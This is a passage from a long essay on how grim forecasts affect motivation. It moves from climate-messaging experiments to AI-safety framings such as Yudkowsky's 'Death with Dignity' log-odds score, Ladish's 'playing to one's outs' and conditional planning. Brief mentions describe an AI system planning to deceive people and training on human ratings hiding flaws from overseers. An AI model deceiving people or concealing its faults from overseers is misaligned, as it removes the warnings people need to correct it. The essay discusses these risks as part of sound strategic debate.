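The doom message was the best of the 11 at getting people to agree to share something, which takes a few seconds, but it was also one of several that reduced tree planting, a tedious task. Gloom is only one possible reason for the reduction. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and people may have had limited time for a survey. One of them, writing a letter to a future generation about one's efforts to protect the planet, was not especially gloomy. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the shorter interventions increased tree planting, though some of the reductions remained. They suggest that vivid accounts of the danger may also have made planting a few trees seem futile. The experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from a sense of futility and how much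 from fatigue.

Another intervention was close to Mann's own message. It told people there was still time to make a difference and gave examples of success, such as the recovery of the ozone layer. It increased support for climate policies, but it didn't get people to plant more trees than the control group either.

The doom message described climate change as potentially terrifying, but it didn't include doomism's claim that it's too late to act. Someone who believes climate change could be terrifying, without believing it's too late, has a strong reason to plant trees. So the results are weak evidence about the effects of believing it's too late, which is the belief that worries Mann most.

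In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted the effects in the United States. The academics did better than the public on belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming no effect. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another large comparison of strategies, found that telling people their own carbon footprint didn't change their behavior, although major environmental organizations promote the method widely. These results are probably a reason to be less confident that a grim forecast will paralyze people or that it will rouse them.

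### When good news weakens motivation

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether such news would encourage people to do more. In the study, 431 people received an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to help reduce climate change than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message didn't make people feel more able to solve the problem, which was the main reason to expect it would motivate them.

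This comparison alone doesn't show whether optimism lowered motivation or pessimism raised it. Either way, reports of progress can make people think that others have the problem under control. A research leader who cheers up her team by listing recent alignment successes may have the same effect, especially if she doesn't mention what remains to be done.

Dire warnings can also backfire by causing disbelief. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes research at Berkeley on people who are committed to seeing the world as stable and fair. Dire warnings threaten that view, and the social psychologist Robb Willer says such people may protect it by discounting the evidence for warming. They then become less willing to reduce their carbon footprint because they have stopped believing in the danger, not because they have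 despaired. A speaker who sees only that the audience did nothing could easily confuse the two reactions.

### Hopes and doubts that go with action

In 2019, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues published an analysis of a survey of 1,310 Americans, which left out people who were very sure that global warming isn't happening. They distinguished four attitudes:

- *Constructive hope* is the expectation that people will solve the problem.
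- *False hope* is the expectation that nature, God or technology will solve it, so nobody needs to worry.
- *Constructive doubt* is the worry that people could solve the problem but won't do enough.
- *Fatalistic doubt* is the belief that nothing people do can help.

Constructive hope and constructive doubt both predicted more willingness to take political action, such as signing petitions or writing to officials, while false hope and fatalistic doubt predicted less. The link between constructive hope and political action was stronger among people who also had constructive doubt. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) cites the findings as evidence that some kinds of pessimist are highly motivated. By this definition, a researcher who gives alignment a 5% chance because she thinks companies won't be careful enough has constructive doubt rather than fatalistic doubt.

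The findings link fatalism to inaction, but that link may have little to do with doomers, and so may not support Mann's warning about inaction. The measure of fatalistic doubt combined "it's already too late" with "you can't fight Mother Nature," and many people who agree with the second would reject the science that doomers rely on. Fatalistic doubt also correlated with false hope (0.64), which would be surprising in people who think civilization is about to collapse. In an earlier survey in which people gave their doubts in their own words, only 6% said it was too late, while 10% mentioned nature or God.

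The survey also can't show whether hope causes action. People who take part in a campaign may become hopeful because they meet others who care. Grecni and colleagues interviewed dozens of people at a climate march in 2014, and some had no hope until they arrived and saw the crowd. Others still had none and were marching out of duty, much like Carol, who works hard with poor odds and no comfort.

Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, combined 46 studies and analyzed the two kinds of evidence separately. In the correlational data, people who reported more hope were somewhat more engaged with climate change (a correlation of 0.18). The correlation depended heavily on what they were hopeful about. It was 0.40 for hope about actions they could take themselves and −0.40 for hope based on denying the problem.

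In the experiments, trying to make people more hopeful increased their engagement by only 0.08 of a standard deviation. Messages that society could solve the problem, the most common type, had an effect of 0.05, which wasn't statistically significant. The effects were small partly because the interventions increased hope itself by only 0.31 of a standard deviation. If the 0.18 correlation between hope and engagement were entirely causal, that increase in hope should raise engagement by about 0.06 (0.31 × 0.18), which is close to what the experiments found.

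So hope may have a modest effect on action. If it does, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most, but Geiger and colleagues found no such pattern once they left out one unusual study. Perhaps the messages that worked did so for another reason, such as telling people what to do, and hope was a side effect. Most of the experiments also measured engagement immediately, so they can't show whether hope keeps someone going for years, which is what a researcher needs.

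### Active hope

In *Active Hope* (2012), Joanna Macy, an environmental activist and scholar of Buddhism, and Chris Johnstone, a doctor who teaches resilience, describe hope as something people do rather than something they have. To practice it, a person first looks clearly at the situation, including what is painful about it. She then names what she wants, or at least the direction she would like things to move. Finally, she takes a step in that direction.

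Active hope doesn't require optimism, because a person can begin without estimating her chances. The researcher at 5% might look honestly at how fast companies are building more capable systems, decide that she wants them to find dangerous flaws before release, and spend the afternoon writing a test for one such flaw, just as she would at 2% or 20%.

As with Pettit's cognitive resolve, she should still choose her projects by the odds she actually believes. She can do this at the first step, because a clear view of the situation should include the odds whenever she has a decent estimate of them.

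The evidence that active hope works is mostly indirect. It includes the strong correlation between engagement and hope about one's own actions, and the marchers who found hope only after they had turned up. Geiger and colleagues also report that two longer programs, which used activities such as training or a computer simulation instead of a message, increased engagement by 0.49 of a standard deviation, about six times the average effect. Like active hope, these programs have people spend time on the problem and practice doing something about it. But there were only two studies, and they appear to be the same two that had no control group and compared people before and after. The participants might have become more engaged anyway, or told the organizers what they wanted to hear.

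### From warming to extinction

None of these results is evidence about whether a forecast is true. If an experiment showed that AI safety recruits work hardest when they hear a P(doom) of 30%, their leader would still need other evidence to judge whether 30% is right.

The findings about how messages affect people apply only partly to AI safety. Participants in the 63-country test spent about 15 minutes on a survey, and only one of the studies that Geiger and colleagues reviewed looked at climate activists. Someone who has given up another career to work on alignment may react differently to bad news. The findings are probably more useful for public campaigns about AI. Belief in climate change averaged 85.7 out of 100 across the 63 countries, and the doom message reduced support for policies among people who were less convinced. A campaign that relies on the most frightening AI scenario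 might get its supporters to share its message widely but lose the people it most needs to persuade.

The bigger difference is that failure on climate is a matter of degree. If the world misses 1.5°C, stopping at 1.8 is still better than stopping at 2.5, so even a person who is certain the target will be missed has a reason to keep cutting emissions. Franzen makes this point about half measures, though he weakens it by treating two degrees as a point of no return, after which he thinks the size of the overshoot probably won't matter in the long run. He also observes that climate change is messy, whereas other apocalypses have a "binary neatness." Human extinction from AI would be binary in this sense.

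Certainty is much more dangerous for someone working on AI than for someone working on climate change, because the "every bit helps" argument works for AI only if people stay uncertain. Suppose that preventing extinction will take some unknown amount of safety research, equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 100, and that the field will complete 10 units in time. The chance of success is 10%. One more unit raises it to 11%, so extra work is valuable even though the field will probably fail. Now suppose someone is certain that the problem needs exactly 90 units. On that belief, extra work achieves nothing unless it brings the total to 90. A climate doomer who concludes that more effort is pointless is mistaken about climate change, but an AI doomer who is certain of extinction, and certain that nobody can even delay it, has reasoned correctly from a belief that the evidence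 doesn't support.

Uncertainty gives the AI safety researcher a reason to work, but less encouragement than a climate campaigner gets. The campaigner can see a coal plant close and know that the world will be slightly cooler as a result. If humanity survives AI, the researcher may never know whether her contribution made the difference.

Some of the harm from AI does come in degrees. Accidents could kill thousands or millions of people without killing everyone, and preventing one would be a success even if AI later caused human extinction. Postponing extinction by a year would also help, because it would give about eight billion people another year of life, just as Franzen's half measures would provide a few more years of stability. A researcher who would be discouraged by an all-or-nothing goal can choose projects that also serve these smaller goals, provided she doesn't neglect the risk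 of extinction.

All-or-nothing language can do harm even when the danger increases gradually. Thunberg told the audience at Davos that "there are no grey areas when it comes to survival," and that either we prevent 1.5 degrees of warming or we don't. This conveys urgency, but anyone who took it literally would have little reason to carry on once warming passed 1.5 degrees. People who say that humanity must stop AI development by a certain year or die take the same risk. If development continues past that year, some of their followers may conclude that they have lost, when they should reassess the odds.

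## Does aiming to raise the odds help when survival looks unlikely?

Climate campaigners who miss a target can still count the tenths of a degree of warming they prevented. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky proposed a similar way to measure progress for people trying to prevent extinction from AI, in a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy." MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organization he co-founded. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity.

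Yudkowsky was concerned about motivation. Someone who aims at survival and puts its chance near zero gets no encouragement from good work, because "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%." He suggested that she aim instead to raise the log odds of survival, a goal she can reach. He called this score dignity. A project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, however small the chance was. He added, with some humor, that anyone who earns humanity one point of dignity earns a hundred for themselves.

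One of Yudkowsky's examples was Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Yudkowsky expected this research, at best, to give someone at an AI company a speculative warning that its system might be planning to deceive people. He expected managers to then find reasonable-sounding grounds to carry on. He still thought it better for humanity to die after such a warning than without anyone having looked.

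He also argued, on practical grounds, that his picture of AI was bound to be wrong somewhere, so the problem might turn out to be easier than he thought. People could take advantage of such a "miracle" only if they had already done much of the work. But he told readers not to count on one, because surprises in difficult engineering usually make things harder.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three options for someone who cares about survival but sees no decent chance of it. She can change her psychology so that long odds don't discourage her, which people rarely manage. She can change her beliefs and decide that success is likely after all. Or she can change her goal from survival to improving the log odds of survival, as Yudkowsky proposes. The argument for changing the goal is that a false belief would distort her other forecasts, whereas a new goal leaves them all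 unchanged. Changing the goal therefore preserves the epistemic-instrumental firewall, but it could still distort her choices if the plan with the best score isn't the one that most improves humanity's chances.

### Which parts were a joke

The post ends with a question about whether it was all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it was, or rather that it was a preview of what he might need to say later. He then tells readers to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

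A MIRI colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, that only the title and the final answer were jokes. The title was a joke because neither a high P(doom) nor a way of coping with it is a strategy. Yudkowsky used figures such as 0% loosely, but he meant the pessimism and the advice about goals. Ladish likewise wrote in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that he had heard Yudkowsky make nearly all the same points on other days of the year.

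The comment also denied that MIRI had given up or that it required its researchers to think this way. The researchers didn't all share the forecast either. Of the five who had answered a survey about a year earlier, three put the risk at 66% or 70%, and the other two at 96% and 98%.

### What one bit is worth

To find the log odds of survival, divide the chance of survival, *p*, by the chance of extinction and take the logarithm in base 2:

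log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Doubling the odds always adds one bit, but the effect on the chance of survival depends on where humanity starts.

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% and raising it from one in three to one in two both count as one bit, but the second adds almost 17,000 times as much probability. By Gowers's arithmetic, the smaller step saves about 80,000 lives in expectation and the larger one more than 1.3 billion. So a person near the bottom of the table is right to feel that her bit matters, though it matters far less than a bit in the middle.

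The score has an advantage when people disagree about the danger. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose plans the post had dismissed as unworkable, rejected most of its factual claims but liked the score. He imagined a research breakthrough that lowered his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The breakthrough is worth ten times as much to Christiano as to Yudkowsky in percentage points, but nearly the same in bits, about 1.2 by Christiano's figures and 1.0 by Yudkowsky's.

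Another reader compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Two people who learn that the first digit is 3 can agree that they have gained about 3.3 bits, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks ten. But to decide whether to switch to a different lock, they would need to know how many dials this one has.

The log-odds score also suits some models of progress better than others. Yudkowsky thinks of the chance of survival as following an S-shaped "logistic" curve, which is almost flat when humanity is far from a solution, steep in the middle and flat again near certain success. Log odds turn this curve into a straight line, so steady research adds bits at a steady rate. In the earlier example, the research needed was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100 units, so each unit added one percentage point. A unit would score about one bit when the chance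 of survival was 1%, but only 0.06 of a bit when it was 49%. Nobody knows which model fits alignment better.

### When the score picks the worse plan

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two plans. The safe plan would give humanity a 0.2% chance of survival. The risky plan depends on an untested idea. If the idea is good, humanity's chance will be 1%, and if it is bad, 0.01%. The funder thinks the idea is equally likely to be good or bad, so the risky plan gives an overall chance of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.01% = 0.505%, more than two and a half times the safe plan's 0.2%.

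If the funder averages the log odds, however, the safe plan comes out a full bit ahead:

- Safe plan: log₂(0.002 / 0.998) ≈ −8.96 bits
- Risky plan: 0.5 × (−6.63) + 0.5 × (−13.29) ≈ −9.96 bits

Choosing by this score would lose about 24 million lives in expectation, because logarithms magnify differences between very small chances. Compared with the safe plan, a bad idea lowers the chance of survival by 0.19 percentage points and a good one raises it by 0.8, but the score falls by 4.3 bits for the bad idea and rises by only 2.3 for the good one.

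The funder can avoid the mistake by working out the overall chance before converting it to bits. The risky plan then scores −7.62 bits and wins. One reader noticed that a gamble's score therefore depends on whether people have learned how it turned out, which can make knowledge look harmful. If someone offered the funder a free test of the idea, the result would on average lower the risky plan's score from −7.62 to −9.96 bits, so a funder who cared only about expected dignity might refuse the test. The expedition leader, by contrast, gained by reading a forecast of mountain conditions.

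The same problem affects anyone unsure how hard alignment is. Suppose a researcher thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.001% or one in three, and she can spend a year on work that doubles the odds in only one of these cases. Both choices have the same expected score, half a bit. But preparing for the easier case adds about 8.3 percentage points to the overall chance of survival, while preparing for the harder case adds 0.0005.

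When several things must all go right, their chances multiply, so it helps to compare improvements by ratio. Suppose researchers have a 1% chance of finding a solution and companies have a 50% chance of using it in time, so the chance of survival is 0.5%. Raising the first figure to 2% doubles the chance of survival, while raising the second to 60% brings it only to 0.6%. Someone who compared only the percentage points added at each step would wrongly choose to work on the second.

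### Betting with more rounds to come

Yudkowsky defended the score by comparing it to betting. A gambler who expects to make many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling her money, even though the bet is favorable on average. If she staked everything ten times in a row, she would have about a 0.12% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. She does better to stake part of her money each time. Similarly, he argued, people near the bottom of the curve should collect gains in log odds that add up, even though the plain probability of survival is what matters in the long run.

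This defence works if enough later progress builds on today's choice. Suppose that after the funder carries out one of the plans, an unexpected discovery multiplies the odds of survival by 1,000. The safe plan then gives humanity a 67% chance of survival. The risky plan gives either 91% or 9%, which averages 50%, so the safe plan was better. But if the discovery multiplies the odds by only 100, the risky plan is better, with a 26% chance compared with 17%.

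Yudkowsky expected a handful of projects to add a few more bits, followed by more bad news. A few bits is far less than a thousandfold improvement. He could reply that he was preparing for a miracle, and the reply has some force, because a 2% chance of the thousandfold discovery is enough to favor the safe plan. But at 1%, the risky plan is better. The funder therefore has to estimate how likely the miracle is and work out the overall chance of survival under each plan, and she can then choose without using log odds.

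The reader who raised the problem also answered the betting analogy, arguing that anyone who expects a long series of gains should include those gains in their forecast now. Doing so would make the forecast much less grim.

Yudkowsky seems to have decided how hard to work based on percentages. He wrote that he fought hardest when humanity's chances looked close to 50%, because effort changes the probability most there, and that he burned himself out to some degree. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard. If he had counted only bits, or doublings of the odds, a year that doubled the odds would have been worth the same effort whether the chance of survival was 0.001% or one in three.

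Log odds are therefore more useful for motivation than for deciding where money and effort should go. A researcher can choose her project by how much it is likely to add to the chance of survival. If she gets discouraged, she can remind herself that the project might double the odds, which is easier to care about than a gain of 0.001 percentage points.

### Playing to one's outs

Ladish, who works on AI risk, accepts the grim forecast for the sake of argument and agrees with the aim of raising the log odds, but he objects to calling this "dying with dignity". When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill people ending their own lives. The phrase makes him imagine someone peaceful who has stopped fighting, which he finds depressing.

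He prefers an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win her the game. If she is far enough behind, trying to limit her losses will almost always fail, so she should work out what her outs are and play as though one of them might come. Suppose two of the forty cards left in her deck would save her, and she will lose unless she draws one next turn. She can know that her chance is 5% and still concentrate on being ready for those two cards.

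Ladish's and Yudkowsky's strategies can differ slightly if a player averages log odds, though Ladish thinks the two differ only in mindset. In a card game, a narrow defeat is worth no more than a crushing one, so a losing player should choose a risky plan with a 0.505% chance of winning over a safe one with a 0.2% chance. Ladish's phrase is a better guide here than Yudkowsky's score.

A card player knows what is in her deck, but one reader of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objected that in life nobody knows all their outs, and that some of the things they take for outs won't work. Suppose someone thinks humanity's only hope is to delay AI by a reckless campaign against one company. The campaign could ruin the company's cooperation with safety researchers, which might have been a better out that the campaigner never noticed. Another reader said that one possible out is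 for the next few years to go less badly than expected. In that case, acting sensibly usually works better than a desperate gamble.

Ladish largely accepts this. He says he doesn't know of any outs now, so playing to them mostly means looking for them. That could mean seeking new approaches to alignment, finding talented researchers, or working on policies that would give everyone more time. Like Yudkowsky, he warns against choosing a comforting but unlikely assumption and relying on it. But he worries more about people who don't try to make good plans than about people who make dangerous ones. His critic replied that doing great damage is much easier than solving alignment, so the harm done by a few reckless people could outweigh the good done by many whom the phrase had helped.

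Another complaint was that the phrase doesn't help people work together. Without shared leadership, a hundred people each playing to a different out could easily get in one another's way.

### Turner's vault

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to the goal itself. He asks readers to imagine that their mother is starving in a locked vault and they aren't professional burglars. They could look for dignified plans, which would work if the door were badly installed, while telling themselves not to expect it to open. Or they could look for a way to get her out. Turner thinks the second search is more likely to succeed and also to turn up the dignified plans. Someone searching this way can still remember that the door will probably stay shut.

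He supports this with an older essay in which Yudkowsky warned against trying to try. Someone who only wants to have tried to make a million dollars can be satisfied with buying a lottery ticket, while someone who wants the money will notice that the ticket is a bad plan. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* makes the same comparison with trying to try, but treats it as a fairly harmless downside of avoiding false beliefs.

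The score as defined avoids this objection. Dignity measures the change in the odds, so a useless attempt earns none, however noble it looks. But a researcher can't check whether her project raised humanity's chance from 0.001% to 0.002%, so she can easily award herself one bit of dignity for working hard. The word "dignity" makes this more tempting. A brave warning that managers were certain to ignore might look good on humanity's tombstone, as Yudkowsky puts it, without having changed the odds.

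One of Ladish's readers defended the word "dignity" by arguing that people judge dignity better than they judge tiny probabilities. If every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, people can't tell which is most likely to work, but they may still sense that one is more dignified than another. This would be a good reason to use the word if more dignified plans tend to be more effective. That is plausible for honest, careful work on the central problem, but less so for quiet administrative work, which may improve the odds a great deal without seeming especially dignified.

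Turner also opposes giving up and spending one's last years at home, because nobody would be left to use a miracle if one came. He would rather build research groups and train newcomers even when no approach looks good, because a good approach would need them if it appeared. He wants the work to be enjoyable, however grim the forecast. Yudkowsky agrees that people should keep working and prepare for surprises, so the two disagree mainly about what people should have in mind while looking for a plan.

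### Reports from readers

Most of the evidence that any of these framings works better than the others comes from personal reports. One reader of Yudkowsky's post wrote that it had helped convince them to try to solve alignment themselves, and set aside four days to see whether they could make progress. Another decided to go out drinking, and a third was in tears. Ladish is very confident that the dignity framing is bad for him, somewhat confident that playing to his outs helps him and people like him, and unsure about everyone else.

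These reactions also mix up the post's terrible forecast with its advice for coping with it, because readers got both at once. Ladish mentions a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail, a message that could be given in the language of dignity or of outs. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes a similar message. It publicly raised doubts about Yudkowsky's record after the 2022 post, because the view that everyone is virtually certain to die soon seemed wrong, and very damaging if the community adopted it. Neither complaint shows that a different slogan would have helped.

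A proper test would give people the same forecast, assign them different framings at random and follow their work for months. Nobody seems to have run one. In the climate experiments, even academics couldn't predict which messages would get people to plant trees, which is a reason not to guess the result here.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* suggests that everyone try the mindset for an hour or two, and assumes that people who find it harmful won't use it. In an hour, someone may learn whether a phrase repels them, but not whether it will keep them working through a bad year. A researcher could learn more by using each framing for several weeks and comparing what she finished. Comparing how motivated she felt would be a poor substitute, since the hopeful participants in the *Where's Waldo?* experiment searched for longer but solved hardly any more puzzles.

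## May a plan assume what its author doubts?

Ladish's card player prepares for two cards that she doesn't expect to draw. This is a *conditional plan*, a plan for the case where some assumption holds, made without believing that it does. Some people in AI safety want to plan for alignment the same way. They argue that if alignment is very hard, humanity is lost whatever anyone does, so everyone may as well plan as if it were easy.

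A researcher can think that alignment is probably very hard and still work on a plan that has a good chance of succeeding if it isn't. This approach is appealing because she can take it without changing her forecast. She doesn't need to plan for the most likely case, but she can go badly wrong if she ignores what her plan would do if alignment is very hard.

### Where effort changes the most

A person choosing what to work on should consider both how likely each situation is and how much her work could change in it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris applies this idea to Yudkowsky's S-shaped curve, whose slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is humanity's chance of survival. A project that would add 1 percentage point when that chance is 50% would add only about 0.04 points at 1% or 99%.

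Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that humanity has a 1% chance of a good outcome from AI, and 10% confident that the chance is 50%. One project would raise the chance by 0.04 percentage points if the first estimate is right and do nothing otherwise. Another would raise it by 1 point, but only if the second estimate is right. The expected gains are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 points and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points, so she should choose the second project, even though she thinks it will probably achieve nothing.

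By this reasoning, optimists should work on scenarios worse than they expect, and pessimists on scenarios better than they expect. Shlegeris wrote that many prominent alignment researchers put P(doom) well below 50% and focused on surprisingly bad scenarios for this reason. Anyone who inferred their forecasts from their work would have thought them much more pessimistic than they were. Mary Phuong, who gave him suggestions for the essay, proposed separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on worlds where they do.

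It doesn't follow that anyone should plan for easy alignment. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if engineers can solve alignment by trying designs and fixing what goes wrong, humanity will probably survive anyway. He therefore recommends focusing on worlds where this process fails. This is a good reason to neglect the very easy worlds, but some of the hard ones may be so hard that nothing helps there either, so effort matters most in worlds between these extremes.

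Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly weighs three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. "Leverage" here means the good a person could expect to do if a given scenario came true. The paper roughly estimates that a future in which AI doesn't seize control would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a very early transition makes a few people more likely to end up with extreme power. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may still have more leverage in the 2027 scenario, but funders probably have more in the 2035 one, because large sums take time to spend well.

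A planner still has to multiply leverage by credence. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by 1 point in the 2035 scenario, where the future is worth 1.4 times as much. Her leverage is 2 in the first and 1.4 in the second. But if she gives the first a 10% chance and the second 30%, the products are 0.2 and 0.42, so she should prepare for 2035.

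Forethought points out that work aimed at the earliest date isn't wasted if AI takes longer, because it builds a research community that can move on to other problems. A plan that assumes alignment is easy may have much worse side effects.

### What the plan does if alignment is hard

Suppose a careful company wants to build very powerful AI as fast as possible with today's training methods, to beat careless rivals. The researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy. If it is, the methods will work, and having the careful company in front raises humanity's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. If alignment is hard, rushing lowers it by 4 points.

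Some of this harm would come from lost time, and more could come from lost warnings. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others. He thinks training AI on human ratings has the same effect, because it removes the problems people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. This does little damage if few serious problems escape notice, but if many do, the company loses the warnings that would have led it to stop.

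With some illustrative figures for survival, the whole effect of the plan is:

| | Credence | Survival without the plan | Survival with the plan | Effect on overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 20% | 60% | 70% | +2.0 points |
| Alignment is hard | 80% | 6% | 2% | −3.2 points |
| Overall | 100% | 16.8% | 15.6% | −1.2 points |

The plan makes survival less likely overall, even though the first row shows a gain of 10 points. It would break even if the harm in the hard case were 2.5 points, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. If the harm stays at 4 points, the researcher would need a credence in easy alignment of at least 4/14, or about 29%, for the plan to break even.

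The table also shows how much the tempting argument depends on the phrase "lost anyway." Humanity has a 6% chance of survival in the hard case, which is easy to round down to zero. If the chance were zero, the plan couldn't lower it, and the argument would be right about survival. It would also be right for any chance below 2.5%, because a plan can't take away more chance than there is. So the argument depends on a small number that nobody can measure, and anyone who likes the plan has a motive to round it down. Even with no chance of survival, a rushed plan could do harm by bringing extinction forward.

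### How assumptions pile up

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky warned readers against acting as if a clever scheme will work on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. He objects partly because people who do this tend to make one convenient assumption after another. When they come across an unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it's true, so they assume it's false. Then they do the same with the next one, usually without keeping count. He thinks even if expected value could justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

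If a plan needs five independent assumptions and each has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. A planner can therefore end up relying on a very unlikely combination of assumptions, even if each one seemed like a reasonable gamble when she made it.

Suppose the company's plan adds 10 points if everything it assumes is true, and removes 4 otherwise. If it makes one assumption that has a 30% chance of being true, its expected effect is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 points, so the plan is barely worthwhile. With a second independent assumption at 30%, the expected effect falls to 0.09 × 10 − 0.91 × 4 = −2.74 points. Yudkowsky's limit of one such assumption is about right, at least in this case.

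But multiplying probabilities can make a plan look worse than it is. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied only 25%. A candidate who gets through four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. The right probability for each stage is therefore its probability *given* that the earlier stages went well, but even people who know this tend to adjust too little.

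Assumptions about alignment may be connected in the same way, since whatever makes one problem easy could make others easy too. If the first assumption has a 30% chance of being true, and each later one has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.3 × 0.8⁴, or about 12%. That is about fifty times the 0.24% for independent assumptions. Yudkowsky himself regards listing stages and multiplying as a doomed method, and Arbital notes that a motivated sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages. The 0.24% figure therefore illustrates how unlikely a plan can become when someone doesn't keep count of its assumptions, and a particular plan may do much better.

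Yudkowsky's other main objection is that the surprise a planner bets on probably won't be the one that saves humanity. In his view, a "miracle" would help only people who had kept working on the problem as it really looked. Suppose ten equally likely surprises could each save humanity, and exactly one will occur. A researcher who prepares only for her favorite has at most a 10% chance of being ready for the right one. If she instead builds skills and tools that give her a 30% chance of exploiting whichever one occurs, she is at least three times as likely to be able to help.

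### Working backward from success

The engineer Eric Drexler defends planning for futures in which many hard problems have solutions. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, he distinguishes spectators, who trace events forward and estimate the odds, from participants, who start with success and work backward to what it requires. He thinks nothing else will matter unless superintelligent AI is steerable, so people planning for any future worth having can assume they will have powerful, steerable AI to help them.

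Computer security is one of his examples. A superintelligent system could exploit any flaw in software, so security may require programs that come with mathematical proofs of correctness. Writing such proofs for the world's software looks impractical unless AI does most of the work, but very capable AI is available in the future this plan is meant for.

Silver needed the same correction. Suppose there is a 5% chance of steerable superintelligence, and the chance of securing the world's software is 10% overall but 60% if steerable superintelligence exists. The chance of both is then 5% × 60% = 3%. Multiplying the two overall chances gives 0.5%, which is far too low.

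But Drexler goes too far when he concludes that debating the odds is pointless. A funder with money for only one project has to choose between securing software and making AI steerable. Securing software helps mostly in the 5% of cases where AI can be made steerable, so she needs that estimate to compare the two projects.

Drexler's starting assumption is also open to challenge. *AI optimization not options or optimism*, a reply by a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, calls the choice between being a spectator and being a participant a false one, because engineers depend on scientists' predictions. It argues that too many people are already acting, on projects that others predict will end in disaster. It also suggests that Drexler has left out a path to success, an international treaty to pause development until the science is ready. If such a treaty is possible, humanity could survive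 for a long time without steerable superintelligence by not building superintelligence.

Whether an assumption is safe to plan on depends partly on whether humanity could survive if it were false. If humanity couldn't, a plan that relies on the assumption can't lower the chance of survival in the cases it ignores, because that chance is already zero. The expedition leader can assume good weather when she plans the final day, but not when she decides how much food to leave for the descent, because a team that turns back in a storm can still get home.

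In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish contrasts "comfortable improbabilities" with things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it's legitimate to start work on one even if the others look unlikely. But it is hard for people to tell what every successful plan requires from what only their own plan requires. As one of his readers observed, people rarely tell themselves that nobody on earth has thought of another approach, but they assume it when they fail to ask whether anyone has.

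A success story can also be useful without being a plan. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published "Success without dignity," which describes how humanity might avoid an AI takeover even if the AI safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. In his story, aligning AIs about as capable as humans is fairly easy, perhaps with help from other AIs trained to point out dangers. The aligned AIs greatly outnumber the misaligned ones and help people find better alignment methods, fix security flaws or persuade governments to regulate.

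Karnofsky says that danger is likely by default and that readers will easily find ways for his story to fail. He puts the chance of avoiding a takeover in such a future above 10%. He thinks each of the three main objections he considers is less than 50% likely to be right, but if each had a 40% chance and they were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was right. His conclusion doesn't require the story to be likely, though. He uses it to argue that humanity's chances aren't near zero, so many kinds of ordinary work could improve them. People can accept this argument and still prepare for hard alignment.

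### Nine predictions at 70%

Planners who work backward from a goal often find a gap between what they can do and what success requires, and they are tempted to fill it with an assumption. Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops, saw this happen and described it in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024).

Arnold used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players push words around to change the rules. Players normally experiment as they go, but he asked participants to study a level, write out a complete plan, give each step a probability, and try to solve the level on the first attempt. They had to guess how any unfamiliar part of the game worked.

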